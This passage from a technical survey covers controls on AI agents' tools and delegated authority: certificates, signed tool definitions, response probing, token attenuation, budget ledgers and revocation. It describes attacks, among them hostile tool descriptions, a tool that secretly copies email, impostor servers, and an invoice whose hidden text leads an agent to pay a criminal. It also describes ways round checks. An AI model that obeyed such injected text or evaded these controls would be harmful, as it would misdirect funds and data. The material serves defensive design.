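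### Drift rates and attack rates

Nobody has measured what share of tool changes are malicious. Kraishan's scanner looked for tool descriptions with obvious hidden instructions, of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated, and found none. Kraishan calculates from this that fewer than 0.03% of the scanned servers contain such descriptions. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it searched. It could also miss instructions in disguised wording, and it read published source code, which may differ from what a remote server runs.

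The methods behind the drift rates would also have had trouble detecting the attack in `postmark-mcp`. Comparing tool descriptions would have found nothing, because the harmful line was in the code. The tool would probably also have passed a test of its responses, because it still reported that it had sent the email. Comparing registry entries could at most have shown a new version number, which thousands of harmless updates also produce. The small number of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

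The rates are more useful for estimating how much work Zhou's rule would create. At Bharti's average, an agent using ten servers would have about one changed registry entry a month and one changed description every three months. A finance manager could review that many requests carefully. The true number for a working agent may be higher, because firms may rely on servers that are updated more often than most in the registry. Half the servers there have at most one star on GitHub, a rough sign that few people follow them. Each request also has to contain enough information for her to judge it. If the firm had used `postmark-mcp` and she had seen only the name and description of its email tool, she would have had no reason to refuse version 1.0.16.

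## Binding an agent's tool set to its credential

No one could tell from the name and description of the email tool `postmark-mcp` that it had begun copying messages. Zhou therefore proposes that an agent's certificate contain more information about each tool, including a hash of its code where the code is available. A service can then detect a change and apply the rule that changed capabilities need a new approval.

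### The fields of the certificate

Zhou calls this a capability-bound certificate and bases it on X.509, the format that websites use for their certificates. The invoice agent's certificate would have these fields:

| Field | Content for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | `invoice-agent` |
| Issuer's identifier | The finance manager |
| Public key | The agent's own key |
| Model | Provider, name and version |
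| Tool manifest | Identifier, version, hash and permissions of each of the three tools |
| Limits | The most sensitive credentials the agent may use, how many levels of further agents it may authorise, which models they may run, and a maximum rate of use |
| Reproducibility | How closely a second run of the model should match the first |
| Validity | Start and end times |
| Signature | The finance manager's signature over the other fields |

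The model and tool fields are the main additions to an ordinary certificate. The model field is only a declaration, and a verifier needs other methods to test it. No field holds the manager's 5,000-euro limit, but the firm could write it into the permissions for `draft_payment`.

### Comparing the manifest hashes

Suppose for now that the firm runs the tool server itself, from source code that the vendor publishes. The approved manifest might look like this, where c1, c2 and c3 stand for the hashes of the three tools' source code:

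```
tool              version   code hash   permissions
draft_payment     1.4       c1          draft payments up to 5,000 euros
lookup_supplier   2.0       c2          read supplier records
read_invoice      3.1       c3          read invoices
```

The issuer's software sorts the tools into a fixed order, encodes the list in a standard binary format and hashes the result with SHA-256:

```
H = SHA-256(canonical({(identifier, version, code hash, permissions), ...}))
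```

The manager's signature covers H1, a hash of the agent's tools. When the agent later asks for access, the verifier hashes the agent's current tools and allows access only if the result is also H1.

| Event | Current hash | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The manager sends another invoice, and nothing else changes | H1 | Allowed |
| The server adds `update_supplier` | H2 | Refused |
| `draft_payment` gains an input for the payment date, which changes its code hash from c1 to c4 | H3 | Refused |

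The new invoice has no effect because the conversation is not part of the manifest.

The comparison is all or nothing. If the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in `read_invoice`, the agent also loses access to `lookup_supplier`. Removing a tool would have the same effect, even though it leaves the agent able to do less. The firm can't tell from the hash which tool changed, so it has to keep the full manifest if it wants to show the manager the difference.

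In Zhou's measurements on an Apple M2 computer, computing the hash took only about 5 microseconds for 10 tools and 52 for 100. In a test with five agents and live calls to Claude models, the framework detected both an added tool and a tool with replaced code, while a setup using only OAuth detected neither. The framework raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs with 630 tool calls. Zhou constructed the attacks, so the test mainly shows that the comparison works as designed.

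A more serious difficulty is that if the bank receives the current tool list from the agent's own program, an attacker who controls that program can hide the extra tool by sending the approved list. The check therefore needs a trustworthy component that monitors the agent's actual tools, such as a proxy that its tool calls pass through. Even a proxy can't detect a tool that the agent reaches by another route.

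Sending the whole manifest to every verifier also tells other companies which tools the firm uses. Zhou offers a variant based on BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove facts about a certificate without revealing the rest of it. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1. But in this variant the agent computes the current hash itself, so the proof can show that the agent has a list matching its certificate, not whether it also has tools that aren't on the list.

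### Other places to put the signature

In the invoice example, the customer who approved the tools signs the certificate. In other designs, the tool's provider or a third party signs it.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which each provider signs the definitions of its own tools. A definition includes the tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, version and required permissions. Any change requires a new version and a new signature. The client checks the signature and then compares the definition with the one the user last approved:

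- If the tool is new to the client, it asks the user to approve it.
- If the version number is higher, it asks again.
- If the version is the same but the content has a different hash, it records possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older, the client's own policy decides whether to allow, warn or block.

The finance manager would therefore get a separate request for `update_supplier`, and the three existing tools would keep working. In a variant that uses OAuth, an identity provider issues each tool a signed token containing the tool's identifier, version and scopes. The client then has to trust a few identity providers but doesn't need every tool provider's key.

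A provider's signature makes impersonation harder. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could not have signed as Postmark without Postmark's private key. But he could have signed under his own name, and his signature on version 1.0.16 would have been valid. The client would have asked users to approve an update whose description and permissions had not changed.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack that their design, ETDI, would have trouble stopping. The provider of a wallpaper program changes its server code so that the program also uploads the user's financial documents, but keeps the same version number. ETDI can include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns, and this hash changes if the contract does. But if the provider can add the upload without changing the contract, the tool needs no new definition and the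 client has nothing new to check.

Server admission is a coarser control. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system motivated by the wish to let an agent use Google's Gmail server without giving it every tool there. A server publishes a signed document stating its identity and its clearance, which is the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The host checks the document against a fixed set of trusted keys and confirms that the signer may vouch for that clearance and that the clearance is high enough for the task. Separately, the host keeps its own list of permitted tool names for each server and blocks calls to any other tool before they reach the network. Google publishes no such document, so for Gmail the host relies on a locally signed connector.

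This would block `update_supplier`, because the name isn't on the firm's list. It would not detect a new description for `draft_payment`, because the signature covers the server's identity and clearance but not its tool definitions. Metere states that changes after admission are outside the design and need a separate monitor.

Metere tested the list with 27,025 different tool names that a small language model invented to get past it, using tricks such as lookalike letters and invisible characters. The host refused all of them. A program that accepts only exact matches should do this, and the result provides little evidence about attacks through permitted tools. The smaller set of handcrafted tests was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not properly tie a signed document to the server presenting it.

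Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, combine provider signatures with a log. The server signs a record for each tool:

```
record = Sign(hash of definition, version, time, hash of dependencies)
```

Before every call, the client checks that the signature is valid, the definition has the hash that the user approved, the version is not older than before, and the dependencies match versions known to be good. The version check prevents a server from returning to an old version with a known weakness, which ETDI leaves to local policy. The dependency hash guards against pinned servers fetching different libraries when they are reinstalled. For a remote server, though, the client relies on the server's own report of which libraries are running.

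The log resembles certificate transparency, which records websites' certificates in public logs. If many clients shared such a log, a server that signed a special definition for one customer would leave a record that others could find. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented their design. They estimate from measurements of similar components that these checks would take less than 2 milliseconds per call.

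The designs respond differently to three changes on a remote server:

| Design | New tool | New description for an approved tool | New code behind the same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-bound certificate | Refuses all access | May miss it | Misses it |
| ETDI | Asks the user | Asks the user | Misses it unless the API contract changes |
| Attested server admission | Refuses the tool | Misses it | Misses it |
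| Signed tool records | Refuses the tool until approved | Refuses the tool until approved | Misses it unless the server reports new dependencies |

The certificate may not detect a change to a closed tool's description. When a tool's source code isn't available, the manifest contains a hash of its public descriptor, which Zhou defines as the tool's name, version and API schema (the format of its inputs and outputs). That definition leaves out the descriptive text that the model reads. A firm that adopts the scheme should add this text to the descriptor, since Invariant Labs showed that a hostile description can redirect an agent's other tools.

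### Tools that a hash describes poorly

In the original example the vendor runs the server, so the firm never sees the code. If the vendor replaces the code behind `draft_payment` but leaves its descriptor unchanged, the manifest hash is still H1 and the bank accepts the agent. Zhou acknowledges this limit. Acharya and Gupta list it as an open problem for signatures in general. A signature can show that a tool's definition has not changed, but not that the tool still behaves as defined. They expect a solution to require a combination of methods, including monitoring tools' behavior and builds that anyone can reproduce from the source code.

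Publishing source code only partly solves the problem. A source hash identifies the code the developer wrote, but the running program also includes libraries, and someone has to confirm that the program was built from that source.

Some tools are hard to describe even when the firm has all their code. Suppose the firm adds `run_code`, which executes any program the model writes, so that the agent can add up long invoices. The manifest can identify the interpreter exactly, but it can't list what the agent might do with it. The agent could download a web browser or send requests straight to the bank without changing the hash.

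Zhou calls such tools unbounded, unlike tools such as a web search, whose inputs and outputs have a restricted form. The manifest correctly records that the agent has an unbounded tool but puts no useful limit on what the agent can do with it. A restricted form lets the manager understand what she is approving, but it doesn't make a tool safe. For example, `draft_payment` accepts only three values and can still send money to a criminal.

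Zhou says unbounded tools can either be run in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) or be monitored while they run. Monitoring can require a lot of computing power because no method can decide for every program whether its output is safe, and the only universal way to confirm what a program produced is to run it again. Zhou concludes that full verification uses at least as much computing power as the original work, which leaves at most half of the total for useful tasks.

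Zhou's informal argument applies to checking the whole computation, which a firm often doesn't need to do. It could instead run `run_code` in a sandbox with no network access and no files except the current invoice, so the code could add up the lines but couldn't contact the bank. The manifest should include the sandbox's settings, because removing the sandbox would expand the agent's powers far more than adding most new tools would. A dedicated `add_amounts` tool would be simpler still.

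### Approving every update or allowing a range

Exact hashes require a new approval whenever a tool changes. Zhou considers a deployment with ten tools that each change weekly, which would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Zhou calls this negligible because each operation takes less than 100 microseconds. The computing time adds up to about a twentieth of a second a year, but if the finance manager spent five minutes on each update, she would need 43 hours. Judging by Bharti's figures, the actual number of updates may be far lower.

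Zhou suggests reducing the work with certificates that renew automatically and wildcard versions such as `web_search@^2.0`, which usually means any version from 2.0 up to but not including 3.0. Both are hard to reconcile with the framework's first requirement, that any change in capability have "explicit re-authorization by a human or organizational principal". An organisation might meet this requirement with a standing rule, such as accepting minor updates that pass a scan. The agent's safety would then depend on the rule and the scan, and the signature would show only that someone had applied them.

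Zhou doesn't explain how a wildcard fits into the manifest hash, and the two conflict. If the manifest keeps the exact code hash, every update still changes H1, so the wildcard saves no work. If it drops the code hash, any code with a matching version number passes. The malicious version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` would have matched `^1.0`, as would its harmless predecessors.

A firm could use exact hashes for tools that move money or change records, and wildcards for the rest. The wildcards carry a risk, because a new description for one tool, such as the currency converter, can change how the agent uses `draft_payment`. To reduce that risk, the firm could accept new code for the converter automatically but require approval for any change to its description or inputs. The converter's owner could still change what it returns, since its code would no longer be tied to an exact hash.

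### Recognising a tool by its responses

A firm that can't inspect a tool's code can still test what the tool does. In ProbeID, Chen and colleagues compare a tool's present responses with responses that it gave while the firm trusted it. For `lookup_supplier`, the method would work as follows:

1. When the firm approves the tool, ProbeID generates valid inputs, called probes, from the tool's input format. They include boundary values and combinations of optional fields. ProbeID sends them to the trusted tool and stores the responses. In the agent tests, each tool had up to 512 probes.
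2. It removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a standard order.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly draws m of the stored probes at random and sends them to every candidate, meaning every tool that might be the right one.
4. It scores each new response from 0 for a match to 1 for complete disagreement, and averages the scores for each candidate.
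5. It selects the candidate with the lowest average. If even that average is too high, or if the second candidate is almost as close, it declines to choose.

The number of probes depends on how much an impostor's behaviour differs from the genuine tool's. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the closest candidate gives a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

```
m > (2/γ²) × log(2(n+k)/δ)
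```

Here n is the number of registered tools and k is the maximum number of impostors, so there are at most n+k candidates. The gap γ is the smallest amount by which a wrong candidate's expected score exceeds the genuine tool's. The logarithm is natural.

Suppose there are ten candidates, the gap is 0.2 and the firm accepts a 5% chance of error. Then

```
m > (2/0.2²) × ln(2 × 10/0.05) = 50 × ln(400) = 299.6
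```

and 300 probes are enough. Since each candidate receives all of them, the check takes 3,000 calls. With a hundred candidates the number of probes rises only to 415, but with ten candidates and a gap of 0.1 it rises to 1,199. Many impostors are therefore a smaller problem than one impostor that behaves almost like the original.

The proof assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that ProbeID draws the probes at random, and that one response doesn't affect the next. The first assumption often fails in practice. If someone replaces the vendor's server, the firm sees a single `lookup_supplier` at the usual address and has no other candidate to choose. In that case, ProbeID accepts the tool if its average score is below a threshold. At the same 5% error level, the threshold for a tool that always gives the same answers is 0.060 with 512 probes but 0.51 with seven.

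Chen and colleagues tested this situation on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools. The tasks involved mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced the servers with versions that had identical tool descriptions but returned some wrong values. They later sent each of the agent's calls to the original servers to see which values were wrong.

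| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Checked calls that returned wrong values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | – | 102 |

Two repetitions gave the same numbers of affected tasks. ProbeID refused nothing when the servers were genuine. The benchmark's measure of task success was perfect in every condition, including the one in which 15 tasks received wrong values, so a firm that only monitored whether its agent finished its tasks would not have noticed the problem.

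All 20 remaining errors came from two tools that passed with a score of exactly zero. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. Its probes requested determinants of matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered tools both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other converts batches of measurements. ProbeID's generator could produce only seven different probes for this tool's complicated input format, and none used a conversion type the researchers had altered. More draws from the same probes would never expose either change, so the firm would need better probes, such as one that creates a matrix and then requests its determinant.

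An attacker could exploit this weakness. Suppose the firm has 10,000 suppliers and the altered `lookup_supplier` returns a false account number for only one of them. If the firm chose 512 suppliers at random as probes, it would have about a 5% chance of including that one. Even then, one wrong answer would raise the average score by at most 1/512, or 0.002, far below the threshold of 0.060. Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in a separate study of 38 tools, where a replacement that changed one answer in twenty passed on 14 of the 22 tools that ran locally.

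The checks also required about 500 extra calls per decision. A simpler version did as well with about a fifteenth as many probe calls. It counts a response as wrong if it differs from the stored one in any way, whereas the original score gives partial credit for matching fields. With 32 probes per decision, the simpler version left 22 wrong calls and 8 affected tasks. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions only once, using tools that gave the same answer each time. An exact comparison is less suitable for tools whose answers normally vary.

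The firm still needs approvals when it uses ProbeID. If it accepts a legitimate update that changes the tool's answers, it has to record a new set of trusted responses. ProbeID also misses some real changes. Chen and colleagues applied the simpler version to the data from their eleven-week study of published servers, and it refused only three of the seven tools whose responses had changed. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded probe each.

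The method suits `read_invoice` and `lookup_supplier` better than `draft_payment`, because probes are real calls and 512 probes could create 512 payment orders. Chen and colleagues restrict probes to tools that only read data and to isolated test environments. The vendor could offer a test version of `draft_payment`, but a dishonest vendor could run the code it claims to run there and different code in the live service. The responses also would not reveal secret copying like that done by `postmark-mcp`.

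## Delegated authority and how it is limited along a chain of agents

Checking an agent's tools doesn't establish whose authority the agent uses when it calls them, and this is harder to establish when agents pass work to other agents. For example, the invoice agent might hand 200 invoices to a batch agent, which sorts them and starts a payment agent for each supplier. When a payment agent calls `draft_payment`, the bank needs to know that the agent's authority comes from the finance manager and that no agent in the chain increased it.

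### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If a manager's agent impersonates her, its token identifies only her, so her bank can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation notes that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it. When that happens, a firm that finds a duplicate payment can't tell from the log whether the manager or her agent made it.

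To obtain a delegated token, the invoice agent sends the authorization server one token that represents the manager and another that represents itself. The server checks both, applies the firm's policy and issues a new token. Its `sub` field contains the manager and its `act` field contains the agent. Each further exchange adds a level inside `act`:

| Token held by | `sub` | Current actor in `act` | Earlier actors, nested inside |
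|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Finance manager | Invoice agent | None |
| Batch agent | Finance manager | Batch agent | Invoice agent |
| Payment agent | Finance manager | Payment agent | Batch agent, invoice agent |

The manager stays in `sub` throughout. The earlier agents are "informational only", and the standard forbids services from considering them when deciding whether to allow a call. If the firm discovers that someone has taken over the batch agent, a bank that follows the standard can refuse the payment agent itself, but it can't refuse a token on the grounds that the batch agent appears in its history. The firm's authorization server would have to stop issuing such tokens.

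The delegation history in a token is also weak evidence of what happened. The server signs the token as a whole, but the entries for earlier agents have no signatures of their own. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how an attacker with two or more genuine tokens could combine parts of the tokens' histories into a delegation chain that never occurred. The attacker would presumably still need an authorization server to accept and sign the result. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for validating a chain across successive exchanges, and proposes six alternative formats for recording one.

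Token exchange also doesn't require anyone to reduce the authority an agent passes on. The server may give the payment agent a narrower scope than the batch agent had, or the same scope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this point about OAuth's delegation methods in general, which can record a chain of agents without narrowing the authority passed along it. The missing rule is attenuation, under which each grant in a chain may narrow authority but never widen it.

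### A delegation signed by the user

In token exchange, the authorization server signs everything and the manager signs nothing. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding a statement that she signs herself. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the manager. It is the ordinary OpenID Connect token from her login.
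- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes this agent to act for this user. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with an expiry time and any limits on scope. The manager signs it.

A service that trusts the firm's login provider can check all three. The same information could also go into verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed statements that holders can present without a central provider. South and colleagues expect most organisations to combine these credentials with OpenID Connect, because it already has well-tested methods for renewing and revoking tokens.

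In an example based on South and colleagues' proposal, the manager might write, "Pay our regular suppliers, but never touch payroll." A language model would translate this into structured rules about which records and services the agent may use, and she would review them before they took effect. Ordinary software would then enforce the rules, so they would hold even if an attacker tricked the agent's model. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work. They also recommend restricting resources in preference to tasks, because resources are easier to list. That would keep the invoice agent out of payroll, but a rule that allows `draft_payment` does little to prevent a wrong payment.

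### Agentic JWT

Several agents often run inside one program and share its credentials. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes giving each agent a separate token for each step of a task. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens.) The firm first registers its agents and workflows with the authorization server. For each agent, the server stores a hash of its prompt template, its configuration, and the name, inputs and description of each of its tools.

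When the payment agent needs to call the bank, a software library inside the agent's program computes that hash again and requests a token. The server compares the new hash with the registered one. It also checks that this agent may perform this step of the workflow and that the chain of agents leading to it is valid. The resulting token would include fields like these:

```
workflow_step:     pay_invoice
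initiated_by:      batch-agent
delegation_chain:  invoice-agent, batch-agent, payment-agent
agent_checksum:    hash of prompt, tools and configuration
cnf:               hash of the payment agent's public key
```

As with DPoP, the agent also signs its request with the matching private key.

Unlike Zhou's certificate, this hash always covers the firm's standing instructions and the tools' descriptions. It doesn't cover the code behind `draft_payment`.

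Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every test attack and added less than two milliseconds of delay. Goswami devised the attacks and promises a full evaluation later. A greater concern is that the design treats the agents' program as untrusted but the library inside it as trusted. Someone who controls the program could replace the library with one that always reports the registered hashes, including the library's own. Goswami offers hardware attestation as an optional defence. Goswami has since turned the design into an individual IETF draft, *Secure Intent Protocol* (2026).

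### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Token exchange requires a reachable authorization server at every step. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, criticises OAuth for this dependence and for giving the holder of a token no way to narrow its authority. A macaroon is a token that solves both problems. It relies on an HMAC, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute from a message.

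Suppose the bank keeps a secret key K and issues a macaroon for payments. It computes the first code from K, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "payment token 17")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "at most 5,000 euros")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "at most 2,000 euros")
```

The bank gives the invoice agent the text and t1. The invoice agent adds the second restriction, computes t2, and gives the batch agent the longer text and t2, but not t1. The batch agent can add more restrictions in the same way. To remove the 2,000-euro limit, it would need t1, which it can't work out from t2. When the token comes back, the bank starts from K, recomputes every code and enforces every restriction. If the batch agent had added "at most 3,000 euros", the line would have no effect, because the 2,000-euro limit would still apply.

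Only someone with K can check a macaroon. Biscuits, a related format, use public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check them. According to *AIP*, researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed macaroon-based delegation tokens for agents but have not published a protocol or an implementation. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) specifies a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the permitted values of their inputs. A holder can narrow these permissions offline, for example by restricting `draft_payment` to one supplier.

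*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) combines narrowing with verifiable credentials. In its example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of 5,000 dollars for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent 1,500 dollars, at first only to hold seats. Once the traveller approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the permissions to hold and issues permissions to spend. Each grant is a signed statement linked to the one before it, and the airline checks that every step only narrows the authority. The keys stay in a separate wallet program, so text that misleads a model can't make it reveal them. The paper proposes this design but reports no measurements.

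In a footnote, Subramanian and Sengupta add that whether one grant is narrower than another depends on the domain. Amounts are easy to compare, but two services might disagree about whether permission to pay "office suppliers" covers a firm that sells both paper and furniture.

Agents in a chain also need separate keys. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents that communicate through Google's Agent2Agent protocol and sign their authorizations with one shared key. A valid HMAC proved only that a holder of that key had produced the message. If the firm's agents all shared a key, the batch agent could issue itself an authorization for 5,000 euros and the bank would accept it.

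### The ordering of limits

Zhou states attenuation as a rule for comparing two sets of limits. Let a be the limits in a new grant and b the limits of the agent that issues it. The grant is valid only if a ≤ b, which requires all four of these conditions:

```
tier(a)    is no more privileged than tier(b)
depth(a)   <  depth(b)
models(a)  ⊆  models(b)
rate(a)    ≤  rate(b)
```

The tier is the most sensitive class of credentials the agent may use. Zhou numbers the classes from T0, reserved for humans, to T3. A lower number means more privilege, so an agent limited to T2 can't authorize another for T1. Depth is the number of levels of agents allowed below this one. It must fall at every step, which prevents endless chains. The symbol ⊆ means every model the new agent may run is also on its parent's list.

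Zhou's limits don't include money, but a fifth condition can be added in the same form: amount(a) ≤ amount(b). With two approved models, A and B, the firm's chain might look like this:

| Grant | Tier | Depth | Models | Calls per hour | Euros | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to invoice agent | T2 | 2 | A, B | 60 | 5,000 | Valid |
| Invoice agent to batch agent | T2 | 1 | A | 60 | 2,000 | Valid |
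| Batch agent to payment agent | T2 | 0 | A | 20 | 3,000 | Refused |

The manager's grant would cover 3,000 euros, but the verifier compares each grant with the one directly above it, and the batch agent can grant only 2,000. The verifier would accept a grant of 1,500 euros. The payment agent could not delegate that authority further, because its grant would have a depth of zero and any further grant would need a depth below that, which is not allowed. Since each valid grant stays within the limits of the one above it, the last grant in a valid chain also stays within the limits of the first.

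Designs differ in how they handle a request for more authority than is permitted. *L3M* (2026), a system for running trees of agents, refuses the request and never trims it to the permitted size. *AGENTCAP* (2026) treats it as malformed. Refusal seems safer for payments, because an agent that asks for 3,000 euros and receives 2,000 without being told may start work it can't finish.

### Two agents with the same limit

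The euro limit in the table could apply to each payment or to the month's total. Suppose the manager means a monthly total, and the batch agent, which has a limit of 2,000 euros, starts two payment agents with limits of 2,000 each. Both grants are valid because neither exceeds the batch agent's own limit, but together the two agents can spend 4,000 euros.

Zhou's scheme doesn't prevent this, because it evaluates each agent's certificate separately and no one adds up what the agents have spent. Separate evaluation is, however, a good defence against two low-privilege agents that try to combine their certificates to reach a higher tier.

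*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents which each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. If two agents share 10 euros, each can confirm that its own payment of 6 fits the budget, and together they pay out 12. More checks of the same kind don't help, since neither agent has access to the total spent. The paper's two solutions are a common ledger that checks the total before each payment and a fixed quota for each agent. Quotas need no communication between agents, but if a budget of 2,000 euros is split into 1,200 and 800, the first agent can't pay an invoice for 1,300 even if the second has spent nothing.

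*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites earlier work that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems. In its design, delegation moves part of a budget to the child agent and removes it from the parent in a single operation. *L3M* similarly lends budgets to child agents. It refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget, and the loan returns to the parent when the child finishes.

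### Reserving money before a payment

A ledger has to prevent two agents from reading the same balance and both spending it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe how the Authority Protocol, a design from their company ChainIT, does this. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a payment. The system puts the payer, payee, account, amount, currency and other details into a standard format and hashes them.
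2. The system checks the agent's grant, the firm's rules and whether the grant is still in force.
3. A ledger reserves the amount. It processes competing requests one at a time.
4. If the payment is outside what the agent may do alone, authorized people must approve this exact hash. The system then repeats its checks.
5. The system issues a credential that works once, for this payment only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
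6. The component that sends payments to the bank recomputes the hash from the actual instruction. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and submits the payment.

In the paper's example, two proposals of 4,000 dollars arrive together when an agent has 5,000 dollars left for the month. The ledger reserves 4,000 for one of them, and the other fails because only 1,000 remains. The same method would keep the two payment agents in the invoice example within the batch agent's limit of 2,000 euros. If one reserved 1,840, the other could spend at most 160.

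A reservation also helps when a connection breaks after the system has submitted a payment. If the ledger released the 1,840 euros and the agent tried again, the firm might pay twice. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to find out what happened to the first payment before it submits anything new. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* keeps the amount reserved until there is a receipt or proof that the payment had no effect. If neither arrives, the system may write off the amount but must never spend it again.

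Five ChainIT executives wrote *Provable Authority*, which contains no measurements. The ledger controls only payments that pass through it. If the firm's staff spend from the same budget through the bank's website, the ledger's balance will be wrong. Banks' existing payment systems do not generally accept the protocol's credentials, so each system needs its own connection.

### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also ties authority to one transaction. According to South's OpenID Foundation paper, the protocol uses two signed documents called mandates. The Intent Mandate records the user's instruction, such as "buy paper for the office for up to 2,000 euros". When the agent finds a suitable offer, the user approves that purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. A seller or bank can later compare the two to see what the user asked for and what she agreed to buy.

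If the user has authorized a purchase in advance, the agent may create the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. The protection then depends on how precise those conditions are. An Intent Mandate that specifies a price but no seller lets the agent choose any seller, including a fraudulent one.

AP2 ties a mandate to a transaction by hashing the transaction's contents, which prevents anyone from changing the amount or the payee. Preventing someone from using the same mandate twice requires a further check. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds such a check to AP2 to prevent reuse when several requests arrive at once.

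### Revoking a grant while agents are working

At 10:06 the manager notices something odd and withdraws the invoice agent's authority. The token that the payment agent obtained through an exchange a few minutes earlier is valid until 10:15. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no close link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the first therefore doesn't cancel the second unless the firm has built a way to pass on the cancellation. Without one, the payment agent could keep paying invoices for nine minutes.

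Revocation is even harder when agents narrow tokens offline, because no server keeps a list of those tokens. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if services check tokens entirely offline. They would accept the delay of an online check for most uses. In *AGENTCAP*, the verifier checks every grant in the chain for revocation on each request and never relies on an earlier result.

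The Authority Protocol allows a compromise in which a service may use a stored revocation status for a limited time:

```
current time − time of status ≤ min(limit for this risk, limit in the firm's policy)
```

If the firm's policy lets the service reuse a status for ten minutes but the limit for this type of payment is two, the service must get a new status after two minutes. For a new payee or an unusually large amount, it must check the current status every time. Whoever sets these limits is choosing how long an agent can keep acting on a revoked grant. With a two-minute limit, an agent could still make a routine payment up to two minutes after the manager revoked its grant.

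South's OpenID Foundation paper suggests limiting how many actions a token allows as well as how long it lasts. A software agent can make many payments in nine minutes, but if revocation fails, a token that allows three payments of at most 2,000 euros each limits the firm's loss to 6,000 euros.

Reducing a grant raises a similar problem. *AGENTCAP* compares each grant with a copy of its parent's limits made at the time of delegation. If the manager later lowers the invoice agent's limit to 1,000 euros, the batch agent's 2,000-euro grant would still pass that comparison, so the firm would need to revoke that grant and issue a smaller one.

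Revocation can also remove too much access. Suppose a second manager uses the same batch agent for travel expenses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, a system that revokes individual links between agents. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority to it remains valid. The batch agent could continue with the travel expenses but would lose its link to the invoice agent. Zhou and Zhang also warn about work already in progress, such as a queued message that an agent prepared before someone withdrew approval. A queued payment order needs a fresh check just before it is sent, since revoking the agent's token doesn't remove the order from the queue.

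### The confused deputy

A payment can pass all these checks even if the manager never wanted it. Suppose the invoice agent starts a reading agent that can only read invoices, and gives it the invoice whose tiny print replaces the supplier's account number with a criminal's. The reading agent includes the criminal's number in its summary, and the invoice agent uses that number in `draft_payment`.

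Security engineers call the invoice agent in this situation a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Goswami's list of threats includes a version in which an agent with read-only permissions gets another agent to perform destructive operations. Attenuation worked correctly in the invoice example, since the reading agent had no permission to pay, but it didn't prevent the payment because the invoice agent did have permission.

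The delegation chain for the payment runs from the manager to the invoice agent. It doesn't include the reading agent, which received authority only to read, or the criminal. A chain records who passed on authority, but not who supplied the text that determined how an agent used it. The signatures are valid, the depth is within the limit, and the 1,840 euros are available. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar result for longer chains, in which the final action is "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization".

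Some designs try to put the principal's intent into the token. In Goswami's scheme, the intent field names a workflow step that the firm registered in advance, which blocks an agent from skipping an approval step or using a tool outside its workflow. But paying an invoice is a registered step, and the text of an invoice isn't part of the agent's hash, so the agent would probably still get a token for the criminal's payment. *SentinelAgent* (2026) adds the instruction to each delegation token, both as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. But a vector for "pay the paper supplier's invoice" would hardly distinguish between two account numbers.

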